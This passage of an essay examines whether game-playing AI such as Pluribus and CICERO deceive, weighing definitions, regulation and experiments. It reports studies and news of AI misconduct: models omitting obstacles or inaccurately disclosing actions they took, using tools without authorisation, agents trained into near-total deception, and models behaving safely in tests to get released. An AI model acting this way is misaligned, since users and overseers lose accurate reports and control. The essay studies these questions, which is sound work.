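- Sherwood argues that a business deal affects people who had no part in it. If Zach's customer pays more for a machine that packages medicines, patients may pay more for the medicines. In poker, usually only the players stand to lose.

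Sherwood also argues that expecting a lie is different from consenting to it. He borrows Gil Hersch's example of a commuter who has to live in a high-crime area but has not thereby agreed to be mugged. In a simulated negotiation that Sherwood cites, 96 business students played a buyer who knew a part would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 55% lied and 2% told the truth. A supplier who read that study would expect lies without having agreed to them.

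These criticisms strengthen Rovatsos's case about games, because poker has most of what the critics find missing in business. People choose to play, they know that bluffing is part of the game, and the losses fall mainly on them. Rovatsos mentions only their knowledge, which would not be enough by itself, but they also consented. So it is reasonable to say that Pluribus wronged nobody by bluffing.

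But a player who has agreed to the rules can still be left with a false belief. A boxer who has agreed to a fight can't complain about being punched, but he has still been punched. James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the question of what deceiving is from the question of whether it is wrong, and the 2023 definition addresses only the first. The survey's vocabulary is less neutral. Rovatsos objects to words such as "betrayal", while Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, in the same set of reactions, praises the survey for taking care not to attribute human qualities to machines. Both have a point. The definition does avoid attributing intentions, but "betrayal" suggests a broken duty of loyalty, and few people would think a poker program could owe anyone loyalty.

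Philosophers of sport have terms that avoid this problem. In 1973 Kathleen Pearson distinguished strategic deception, which is part of a game, from definitional deception, which is not. As Holt explains, faking out an opponent on the field is strategic deception, while secretly taking steroids is definitional. By this distinction, Pluribus's bluffs, CICERO's broken promises and any feints by AlphaStar are strategic deception.

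Other philosophers think Pearson's division is too simple. *Deception in Sport* (2014) proposes a fuller classification, and in *Deception in Sports* (2014) S.P. Morris argues that even strategic deception is wrong if it separates a game from the skills that define it. Bluffing easily passes this test, because poker is largely about knowing when to bluff and when to call. Morris also condemns attempts to deceive officials, such as a baseball catcher trying to make a pitch look better to the umpire than it was. The objection about routine strategy therefore applies to only part of the survey. The simulated robot hand misled the reviewers judging it, who were more like umpires than opponents and had not agreed to be fooled.

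Chávez Heras is more concerned with who is responsible than with whether the programs did wrong. He calls the survey's definition "narrow" because it leaves out the people who build a system and give it goals. He says the systems did what they were supposed to do, which is true of Pluribus but not entirely of CICERO, because Meta had tried to stop it from backstabbing. His question about the company also concerns a different deception. If Meta exaggerated CICERO's honesty, it misled the public about the program, whereas CICERO misled England about what France would do. Blaming Meta for the first deception does not rule out the second.

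### Does bluffing predict dishonesty elsewhere?

Most people would not distrust a colleague because she bluffs at poker. They assume that she knows where the game ends, and poker players take that boundary seriously. *Honour Among Thieves*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a player called Mountain Mike, who called an opponent's all-in bet while holding four deuces. Before showing his cards, the opponent shouted that he had four aces. Mike threw his hand away, then saw that the other man had only a seven and a six. The opponent had broken no formal rule, but others had to hold Mike back from hitting him. The article argues that players implicitly agree that they may deceive each other only until someone calls or folds to the final bet. It compares them to boxers, who may not hit each other between rounds.

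Pluribus can't do what Mike's opponent did, because it can't talk. It can only fold, call or raise, and every misleading use it makes of those actions is within the rules. AlphaStar can only give commands to its units. Neither program has had the chance to deceive anyone in a way its game forbids, so their records can't show whether they would stay within the rules if they could break them. The critics are therefore right that a permitted bluff or feint by either program is no evidence of a tendency to mislead people where that isn't allowed, though it is no evidence against such a tendency either.

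CICERO had more freedom because it could write about anything. Its message about a girlfriend is weak evidence of false statements spreading beyond the subject of the game, because the language model was probably copying human small talk.

The remarks by Chávez Heras also contain a reason for concern. Deceit exists in the world, he says, so why would we expect AI systems not to pick it up and use it when it helps them reach their goals? If he is right, a system's behaviour in a new setting will depend on whether misleading people is useful there, and it will matter little whether anyone calls the setting a game. (How far skills learned in games carry over to other settings is a separate question.)

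Bridge would allow a direct test of whether a program can keep to such a limit. The laws that permit deceptive calls and plays also forbid a player to mislead an opponent by a remark, a gesture or a hesitation, such as pausing before playing the only card she holds in a suit (Polish Bridge Union). Researchers could train a program that controls its own timing and penalise misleading pauses in some positions but not in others. If the program stopped making such pauses in all positions but still deceived with its cards, it would have learned something like the distinction bridge players make. If it kept making them in the unpenalised positions, its permitted deceptions would look like part of a wider habit of using whatever works.

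If some of the older programs Liberman mentions bluffed regularly, which he does not say, the 2023 definition probably covers them, yet nobody took them as a warning. We therefore can't conclude that a system is dangerous just because it is labelled "deceptive". Park and colleagues could answer that they are worried about systems that learn to deceive, whereas programmers could write bluffing into an older program. People did sometimes describe older programs in human terms, too. Replying to Liberman's post, Jonathan Cohen recalled the philosopher Daniel Dennett's interest in the way people say that a chess computer "wants to get its queen out early".

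### Claiming to be human

Conventions that permit falsehood usually permit it only on particular subjects. Sherwood notes that the model rules of conduct for American lawyers make an exception for statements about price and what settlement a party would accept. Carson cites a similar distinction in labour law. Since a 1956 Supreme Court case, both sides in wage negotiations have had to be honest about facts that can be checked, such as a company's profits, but not about their own bargaining positions.

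He also describes haggling over a used car when the salesman's phone rang. The caller was a fellow salesman across the room, but the salesman pretended to be talking to a rival buyer who was offering $3,500. Customers may expect a salesman to misstate his lowest price, but that doesn't mean they have accepted that he may invent a rival buyer.

A program's claim to be human resembles the invented rival more than the misstated price. The professionals who played Pluribus knew they were facing a program, but CICERO's opponents in the 2022 league did not, and the message about the girlfriend encouraged their mistake. By joining a game of *Diplomacy*, they accepted that an ally might attack them, but it is much less clear that they accepted being misled about whether the ally was a person.

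The rules of *Diplomacy* do not specify who may play, and people who play online often know nothing about their opponents. But Meta's researchers kept it secret that CICERO was an AI partly because they thought disclosure would affect how people played. Rovatsos's defence of deception in games also depends on disclosure. He says people should know when they are playing against an AI that can deceive them, and he wants the law to require AI systems to be identified whether they deceive or not. By that standard, his defence covers Pluribus but not CICERO in the league.

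In Pearson's terms, the concealment comes close to definitional deception, since Holt describes cheats as playing a different game from the one they nominally agreed to. But Meta would be at fault, because CICERO did not enter itself in the league. Chávez Heras's question about who the deceiver was applies more strongly here than to Meta's claims about honesty.

The laws of bridge cover misleading conduct of this kind regardless of what the player intended. The tournament director adjusts the score if an innocent player draws a false inference from an opponent's remark, manner or tempo, provided that the opponent had no good bridge reason for it and "could have been aware" that it might benefit him. Players are still allowed to deceive through the cards they play. The girlfriend message would fail a similar test in *Diplomacy*, except that it is hard to say what a program could have been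 aware of. For a program, the test could instead be whether its developers could have foreseen the benefit. Like the 2023 definition, this rule does not require intention, but it permits ordinary bluffs.

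## What are the precautionary reasons for a broad definition?

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues defend their broad definition mainly on practical grounds, describing their interest as "ultimately more behavioral than philosophical". They want regulators to be able to correct the effects of misleading behaviour without establishing what an AI system meant by it. They argue that a false belief does harm whatever caused it, that a system's effects on people can be observed, and that protecting people shouldn't have to wait until philosophers agree on whether AI systems have beliefs. They also worry that skills developed in game research could spread to other products.

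These reasons are precautionary because they concern the harm that could result from missing a dangerous system. Someone could accept all of them and still deny that a poker bluff is deception in the ordinary sense. But the reasons have to justify a definition as broad as the survey's, and the regulation that goes with it.

### Leaving the system's mind out of it

Anthony Cohn defended the definition in his 2024 comments for the Science Media Centre. He warned that people have attributed human qualities to machines since the 1960s, when a simple rule-based chatbot called Eliza had this effect on its users. He thought the survey avoids this mistake because its definition does not require a system to know that it is lying or to intend to mislead anyone.

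An advantage of the 2023 definition is that people who disagree about machine minds can discuss what to do about CICERO without first settling their disagreement. Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham, who commented alongside Cohn, doubted that the systems in the survey had deceived anyone intentionally, since programmers had set the systems' goals. He could be right about that, and CICERO could still be deceptive under the 2023 definition.

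But doubt about whether AI systems have beliefs is only a reason to drop the requirement of intention, not to replace it with such a weak one. A definition could require a system to act on information that its target lacks without settling whether the system has beliefs.

The definition also does not stop people from understanding "deception" in the usual way. Cohn, who praises the survey's caution, goes on to say that it is unsurprising that AI systems "have learned to lie", which implies that they know what they say is false. If an expert can slip into this language, a newspaper reader who hears that a poker program is deceptive will probably imagine something with motives.

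### Does the cause of a false belief matter?

Park and colleagues are right that the cause of a false belief hardly matters to the victim. A person who loses her savings because of something a chatbot told her is just as badly off whether the chatbot was scheming or imitating a common misconception.

The false belief is not always harmful, though, because the harm depends on what it leads people to do. In one of the survey's own cases, a test by Thilo Hagendorff, a burglar asks a language model which room contains the more expensive of two items. GPT-4 directed him to the cheaper one 98.33% of the time. This counts as deception under the survey's definition, but most people would want the model to do it. Cohn argues that deceit can sometimes be desirable, for instance when honesty would hurt someone's feelings.

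The survey sets aside chatbots' made-up answers, which is also hard to explain if the cause doesn't matter. These answers mislead people too, and may well do so more often than feints. There is a good reason to treat them separately, but it depends on what causes them. Developers can correct an error and expect it to stay corrected. But if a system earns more reward when people are mistaken, training will tend to produce another way of misleading them after developers block the first.

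Remedies also depend on the cause of the behaviour. Park and colleagues recommend "AI lie detectors", which compare a system's outputs with what it represents internally as true. Such a detector might catch a chatbot that flatters a user while representing the correct answer, but it would not catch one that had learned a misconception from its training data and represented it as true.

### What can regulators observe?

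Cohn also mentions the survey's distinction between truthfulness (saying only what is true) and honesty (saying only what one believes). He says truthfulness is much easier to check, because a language model has no list of its beliefs that anyone can inspect. A definition based on outward effects therefore gives regulators something to measure.

Researchers have begun to measure these effects directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares five measures of deception with human ratings across four dialogue tasks. One counts falsehoods, while another, belief misalignment, concerns what the listener comes to believe.

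The survey has no such evidence for Pluribus or AlphaStar. Effects on belief can be observed in principle, but someone has to ask the people affected or infer their beliefs from their behaviour. A regulator who relied on the survey's method would often have to guess the opponent's mental state instead of the machine's.

Park and colleagues also write that debates about definitions "will provide little comfort" if AI systems undermine trust and spread false beliefs across society. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to delay regulation until philosophers agree about machine intentions. But regulators could act now on a narrower definition that also avoids the question of intention, as consumer law has done for decades.

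### Does deception learned in games spread?

The survey's concern about game research could apply to methods or to trained models. Researchers might reuse a technique they developed for a game, or a model that had learned to deceive in a game might become less honest in its other work.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule) summarises an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and concludes that many of the techniques would transfer directly to higher-stakes areas. For example, programs built for games about hidden traitors exploit trust much as disinformation campaigns do, and chatbots that build rapport with players resemble tools for identity theft.

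This is a reason to watch such research, but it is less worrying in the case of Pluribus, whose strategy is useless outside poker. Its general method for finding good strategies when information is hidden could spread, and a program trained this way would bluff wherever bluffing helped it. Such a program doesn't have to be built from a poker program, either. The survey describes a system that Meta trained in 2017 to bargain with people over a set of items. It learned from bargaining alone to feign interest in items it did not want, so that it could later pretend to concede them.

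Unlike a system built for one game, a language model can play a game and then answer a customer's questions. The most direct evidence comes from *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), in which He, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three games with hidden roles. In one, Werewolves, two players secretly kill the others at night and try to avoid being voted out during the day.

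The model first learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning and penalised it for losing or producing unreadable moves. Its win rate in the three games against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, rose from 33% before training to 57% after imitation and 81% after 180 rounds of reinforcement learning.

Its way of deceiving changed too. The share of its speeches in hidden roles that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 40% after 240 rounds, while the share of speeches stating something it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. (This leaves out one game, in which hidden players routinely copy the others' descriptions.) The other players can check a false claim against the game record but can't easily refute a suspicion.

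The researchers then tested the model outside the games, on 290 conversations from a test called AI-LieDar in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news, such as a product's faulty zipper. A partial lie here means concealing the problem or being evasive about it.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
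| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds of reinforcement | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The model was truthful more often after training on the games than before any training, and the small changes in truthfulness during reinforcement learning were not statistically significant. But the model shifted from outright falsehoods to partial lies.

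That shift is one reason to define deception by the beliefs it produces, as Park and colleagues do, so that the definition covers omissions as well as false statements. A test that counted only false statements would show a large improvement, although a customer who never hears about the zipper may be misled as badly as one who is told there is no problem.

The experiment can't show that practice at deceiving caused the shift. The same training taught the model to cooperate with teammates and find hidden players, and the researchers had no comparison model trained on games without deception. After reinforcement, the model took no action on about 4% of its turns in the conversations, so silence might have replaced some falsehoods. Another language model both played the human and judged the answers. A better test would train one copy only in hidden roles and another only in open ones, then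 give both the same conversations.

The model seems to have learned to deceive Gemma-3-27B in particular. Its win rate in hidden roles against Gemma-3-27B rose from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4% after 180 rounds, but against an opponent it had never played, the rate was 37.5% at both points. Its ability to find hidden players did carry over to the new opponent, with its win rate rising from 40.8% to 57.2%.

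*Four Bridges* (2026) provides evidence of a link in the other direction. It describes a game that gives some players private information and never instructs them to deceive. Methods developed elsewhere to make models more honest also reduced deception in this game, so dishonesty learned in a game might likewise carry over to other settings. The researchers expect behaviour in the game to be relevant to real uses, but they have not tested this.

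Other kinds of training look more dangerous. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that models became dishonest when as little as 1% of the examples in a training set were misaligned, meaning they showed bad behaviour. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues rewarded AI agents for success at role-playing, shopping and search tasks when human raters could see only part of the agents' work, and deception rose to nearly 100%. The simulated robot hand learned its trick in a similar way.

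There is some evidence that training on games can change how a model misleads people in other settings, but none of it shows that the model misleads them more often. Regulators worried about dishonest assistants would learn more from how developers reward the assistants than from whether the assistants were trained on games such as Werewolves.

### The price of a default

Under the survey's default, any system capable of deception would count as high-risk or worse. The developer of a high-risk system would have to assess and reduce its risks, document it, keep records, make it transparent, and ensure human oversight, robustness and information security. Park and colleagues also recommend laws that would make AI systems identify themselves, and more funding for research on detecting and reducing deception. Those proposals depend little on how deception is defined, since an honest chatbot would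 have to identify itself too.

The default classification depends entirely on the definition, and the phrase "capable of" makes it even broader. Every model tested in *Four Bridges* deceived other players, at rates from 6% to 100% with an average of 73%, so all of them would be high-risk or worse. A regulator with limited staff would want to start with the models near 100%, but she couldn't identify them from a category that includes every model tested and every competent poker program.

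The developer of a poker program might easily rebut the default by persuading a regulator that the program is harmless. But the developer would have to do this for every such program, because of behaviour that nobody thinks is dangerous.

Starace and colleagues show how a precautionary scheme could be more selective. They propose four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive algorithms, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Like the survey, they ignore what the researcher intends, but they assess how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable those people are, and how many ethical principles misuse could violate. The worst score determines the level. A deception that the researchers reveal immediately, such as one in a tutorial, needs only ordinary documentation. A longer one inside a game or with people's consent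 also needs controls on access and publication. Only the top level requires researchers to notify a regulator and pay for an outside security audit.

### The standards in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems mostly by what people use them for. Its high-risk list includes uses in hiring, education and policing. The European Commission's summary of the Act puts AI-enabled video games and spam filters in the category of minimal or no risk, for which the Act adds no rules. The survey's default would move a program like AlphaStar from this lowest category to one of the top two.

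The Act deals with deception separately, and its ban can apply to a system in any category. Article 5(1)(a) covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

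A regulator need not prove that a developer wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. Under the Act's preamble, nobody has to have intended the harm either. The word "purposefully" still leaves some doubt about how much purpose the technique itself must involve. The Act relaxes the requirement of intention, as the survey does, but it requires serious consequences.

Starace and colleagues emphasise that the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. That might have helped Meta, which called CICERO purely a research project, if the Act had been in force in 2022. But part of this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and CICERO played against people who didn't know it was a program. Another article of the Act generally requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

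In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used much the same test for deceptive business practices since its policy statement of 1983. A company must have made a claim, left something out or done something else that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, or even that anyone was deceived.

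On that last point, the American standard is broader than the survey's, which requires that someone actually form a false belief. The American standard's other conditions make it narrower in practice. When a practice targets a particular group, the Commission judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group, and a reasonable poker player expects bluffs.

The table applies the three standards to one of the survey's cases, a case like those in AI-LieDar and an invented fraud.

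| Case | 2023 definition | EU ban in Article 5(1)(a) | US deception standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus bluffs against professionals | Deception, if beliefs come in degrees | Very unlikely to apply | Very unlikely to apply |
| A shop's chatbot regularly conceals a faulty zipper | Deception | Unlikely to apply, because the harm is small | Probably applies |
| A chatbot regularly tricks people out of their savings | Deception | Probably applies | Probably applies |

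A game can still breach the legal standards. If a website secretly entered bots in poker games for money, the players' belief that they were facing people would be material, and their losses could be serious. Starace and colleagues mention computer-controlled characters that win players' trust and then get personal details or money from them. In these cases people would have grounds to complain about the concealment or the exploitation, whether or not the program also bluffed.

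### When is a review worth its cost?

The survey's reasons are more convincing if the broad definition only decides which systems deserve a closer look. Let *C* be the cost of reviewing a harmless system and *H* the harm from failing to review a dangerous one. If the probability that a system is dangerous is *p*, skipping the review costs *pH* on average, while carrying it out wastes (1 − *p*)*C*. Assuming that a review always finds the danger, it is worthwhile when

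*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* = 1 and *H* = 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%. A regulator should therefore review even a system that is 90% likely to be harmless, so precaution can justify a broad screen.

Suppose that 1,000 systems meet the broad definition and that 100 of them are dangerous. The 1,000 consist of 500 game programs, 1% of which are dangerous, and 500 chatbots, 19% of which are dangerous.

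| Policy | Needless reviews | Dangerous systems missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Review everything | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Review only the chatbots | 405 | 5 | 505 |

Reviewing every system is much better than reviewing none, but choosing which systems to review using one easily available fact about each is better still. In this example, game programs fall below the 5% threshold. Reviewing them would be worthwhile only if a missed danger did more than 99 times as much harm as a needless review.

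Someone who fears that a deceptive system could escape human control will set *H* far higher than that, which makes the threshold so low that almost any system deserves a review. Park and colleagues have this risk in mind, since they warn of systems that behave safely in tests in order to get released. Rovatsos was less convinced that an ability to deceive creates a risk of losing control if developers are rigorous enough, though he thought that at the time they were not. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it shows that a large *H* has to be plausible for the kind of system in question, and it is hard to see how a program that can only fold, call or raise would escape anyone's control.

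The same reasoning gives a different answer when the regulator has to classify a system. Classifying it as high-risk imposes lasting duties on its developer, and classifying it as an unacceptable risk may take it off the market. If the harm from classifying a harmless system this way is 20 instead of 1, and the harm from a miss is still 20, the threshold rises to 50%. Only 10% of the systems in the example are dangerous, so a regulator who labelled all 1,000 high-risk because they met the definition would be wrong about 900 of them.

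The survey's proposal is weak here because its reasons support screening many systems, but its default imposes the consequences of a finding of deception on evidence that is only enough for a screen. Reviewers could ask whether the system can write freely to people, whether those people know what it is, and what they could lose by believing it. Pluribus would pass quickly, but CICERO would deserve more attention because it could tell its opponents anything and they thought it was human.

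### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers already base costly decisions partly on measured deception. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose the actions it had taken.

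Deception was only part of the reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model also fell short on staying within what users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its limits while still having it push through obstacles.

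Public reports do not make clear exactly what OpenAI measured. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not say which. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the preceding model, includes two tests, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", in its section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. These could be the two evaluations, but one of them may just as well have concerned authorisation.

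A tester can check a model's account of its work against a record of what it did. OpenAI could therefore act on this evidence without settling whether its model has intentions, and in that respect the decision supports Park and colleagues. But the reported failures are much narrower than the 2023 definition. They concern a model's statements to its own user about work she has asked it to do, when she has every reason to expect the truth. They also come from tests of this particular model, which are much stronger evidence than the fact that a model can deceive.

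Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the problems and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the success of this training will depend on what the raters can see, though their own training method brought deception close to zero in the same tasks.

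A worse result in one test does not always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol despite reporting such a result for both in its safety report of 17 November 2026. The report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presumably covers this.

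Failing to mention a problem, such as a faulty zipper, can mislead a user without any false statement. The behavioural definition would count such omissions as deception if they happened regularly and resulted from training the model for something other than accurate reports. Whether they should have delayed the model's release depends on how often they happened and what users stood to lose.

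## Would a definition that requires intention do better?

The obvious way to narrow the 2023 definition is to restore the condition it dropped, that the deceiver intends to mislead. This would exclude stick insects, and probably chatbots that repeat common misconceptions. It probably wouldn't exclude bluffs and feints, because people who bluff or feint usually mean to mislead someone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper for researchers who study the inner workings of AI models, gives feints in sport as an example of deceiving without lying. Restoring the condition would also require finding out what a program intends, and the main proposals for doing so need different kinds of evidence.

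### How can a program intend something?

Francis Ward and colleagues offered an answer in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their definition. One agent, S, deceives another, T, about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

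Philosophers usually require the deceiver to intend the false belief itself. This definition only requires S to intend T's decision, such as folding a hand. That suits programs trained to win, because they gain from what their opponents do, whatever those opponents believe.

The definition applies to a structural causal game, a diagram whose arrows show how chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs affect one another. An analyst can change one part of the diagram and work out how the players would respond. The definition treats belief and intention as facts about these responses.

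An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is sufficient reason for it to choose its policy over some alternative. If the alternative would serve the agent just as well were the outcome guaranteed to happen anyway, then the agent was acting to bring the outcome about.

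Ward and colleagues' definition does not refer to mental states, which is why *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* can call it functional. Park and colleagues' definition is also based only on behaviour, but it requires regular patterns in what a system does, while Ward and colleagues also consider what the system would have done in other circumstances.

### A weak defender who looks strong

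Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only he knows which. He can defend or retreat. An attacker sees his choice and decides whether to attack, which she wants to do only if he is weak. The defender gains 2 if she doesn't attack, and another 1 if he defends when strong or retreats when weak. The table shows what a weak defender gets.

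| Weak defender's choice | Attacker holds off | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 0 |
| Retreat | 3 | 1 |

In equilibrium he always defends, and she attacks only if he retreats. If he is weak, he would rather retreat, but then she would attack and his payoff would be 1 instead of 2. She does well not to attack when he defends, because nine out of ten defenders are strong.

Suppose he is weak and defends. She holds off, as she would if she saw that he was strong, but she would attack if she saw that he was weak. She therefore falsely believes that he is strong. He can see that he is weak, so he doesn't share her belief. If she were certain to hold off whatever he did, he would retreat and collect 3, so he defends to make her hold off. All three conditions hold, so he has deceived her.

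A bluff in the one-bet poker game works in the same way. When the caller folds to a losing hand, he does what he would have done if he had seen a winning one, and he would have called if he had seen the truth. If he were going to give up the pot anyway, the bettor would have no reason to risk 2 chips. An intentional definition of this kind therefore still counts the bluff as deception. (At the exact equilibrium the intention test is less clear, because she already earns as much on average by checking her losing hands.)

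The definition handles some cases better than the survey's. It depends on what the caller does, so nobody has to decide whether a small rise in confidence is a false belief. If he calls a bluff, it has not deceived him. The player who bets on a good hand that happens to be second best no longer counts as a deceiver, because she acts as though she is ahead and so believes it herself.

A definition that requires intention also covers people who leave a false belief in place. Weak and strong defenders both defend, so the attacker's confidence that she faces a strong one stays at 0.9 after he defends. If he is weak, he has only withheld the retreat that would have corrected her. The survey's word "inducement" does not clearly cover this.

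Starace and colleagues apply Ward's definition to a real bluffing program, Solly, which plays a bidding game called Liar's Poker against elite human players. They count its misleading bids as deception but give it the lowest of their four risk levels, partly because the players know what they have agreed to and every game starts afresh. They ask for fewer precautions because the players consent and the bids are harmless, but they still classify the bids as deception.

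### What happens if developers forbid deception?

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train a program not to deceive, which shows what the definition would rule out in practice. They compared two methods. The first removed the link between the defender's choice and the attacker's decision during training, so the defender had nothing to gain by influencing the attacker. The second, called shielding, checked each new policy against the definition and kept it only if it passed. Both produced a defender that retreats when it is weak. Its average payoff falls from 2.9 to 2.8 because it is now attacked one time in ten.

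In the second game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports one to T, who bets on what S saw. S usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten it would gain more by misleading T. Shielding produced honest reports, but removing the link produced no useful ones, because S could no longer gain by telling T anything.

Shielding would also reject any poker strategy whose bluffs sometimes worked, so a developer who adopted this definition as a rule could not build a competent poker program. The 2023 definition would have the same effect if bluffs count as deception under it.

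The check covered every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that larger games might require sampling situations instead. They also held T's policy fixed and gave each player one decision. Applying the test to AlphaStar would require the program itself, not just game records, along with a way to replay its positions with one fact changed and probably the means to retrain it.

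### Does the deceiver know the truth?

Another proposal focuses on what the deceiver knows. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) write that an agent deceives only if it misleads another with false information while "privately maintaining an accurate representation" of how things are. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, compare studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

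This requirement is stricter than Ward's third condition. A person who says whatever pleases his listener, with no idea whether it is true, doesn't believe what he says. He could therefore meet Ward's condition but not this one, because he has no accurate picture of the truth to withhold.

Game programs often meet the stricter requirement easily. Pluribus's bets depend on its own cards, so it has accurate information that its opponents lack. CICERO stored its planned orders, and logs of these would show whether a promise contradicted its plan at the time. Language models are harder to assess, because the prompt that leads to a false statement may also explain it.

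Summerfield and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 telling a worker that it had a vision impairment. A researcher had suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model. The full prompts are unpublished, so it isn't clear how much the model was encouraged to lie. They also object to a study of a model playing chess against a strong program, in which unexpected moves were counted as possible attempts to confuse the opponent. A model could easily play such moves because it is bad at chess. Similarly, an apparent feint in StarCraft may have been an abandoned attack.

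Their remedy is to compare conditions that differ in only one respect. In one experiment, for instance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This shows that models follow instructions, which is much less worrying than a model hiding its abilities for its own reasons.

Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of it. They say that the importance of an outcome should not affect how we judge the evidence for it. This is a fair objection to calling a program deceptive as a precaution. But a regulator could still review the program as a precaution, because even an unlikely danger can be worth checking.

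### Would the system behave differently if its target knew better?

Smith and colleagues want to identify systems that act because of the effect their actions will have on someone else's mind. They propose changing what the system believes about its target and seeing whether its behaviour changes. For example, a dog might whine as if it needs the toilet when it doesn't. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

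They class a human poker player's bluff as tactical deception, their highest level, because she would act differently if she expected her opponent to react differently. Pluribus may not pass this test. It does take account of what a careful opponent might infer, since it balances its bets so that they don't reveal its cards. But it learned its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, and it had no input for whether a particular professional had become suspicious or had glimpsed its cards.

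A developer could change that by sometimes showing opponents the program's cards during training and letting the program know when this happened. The program would learn to stop bluffing in those hands because such bluffs lose chips. It would then be sensitive to its audience, though it would still learn in the same way. So failing this test may reflect what a system can observe as much as how it makes decisions.

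The test is hard to apply to language models. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. This works well for people and animals because their beliefs are fairly stable and we can usually guess what they want, such as food when they are hungry. But researchers disagree about whether language models have any drives.

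Intention is hard to judge when a model may take a scenario for fiction. One prompt in a test called MASK casts the model as a secret service agent, and the president asks whether anyone has broken into a secure site. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false reassurance, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of whoever wrote such prompts, it often said AI safety researcher. If it knew it was writing fiction for a researcher, it is unclear whom it was trying to mislead.

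Changing the prompt may also change the belief the researcher is trying to test. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think the prompt changed the model's belief about its own identity. If so, Gemini was mistaken, not lying, when it said it was Qwen.

Sometimes the rest of an answer indicates the motive. Another prompt warned Google's Gemma 3 that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. A system trying to fool the user would presumably have left out the explanation. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still giving a letter.

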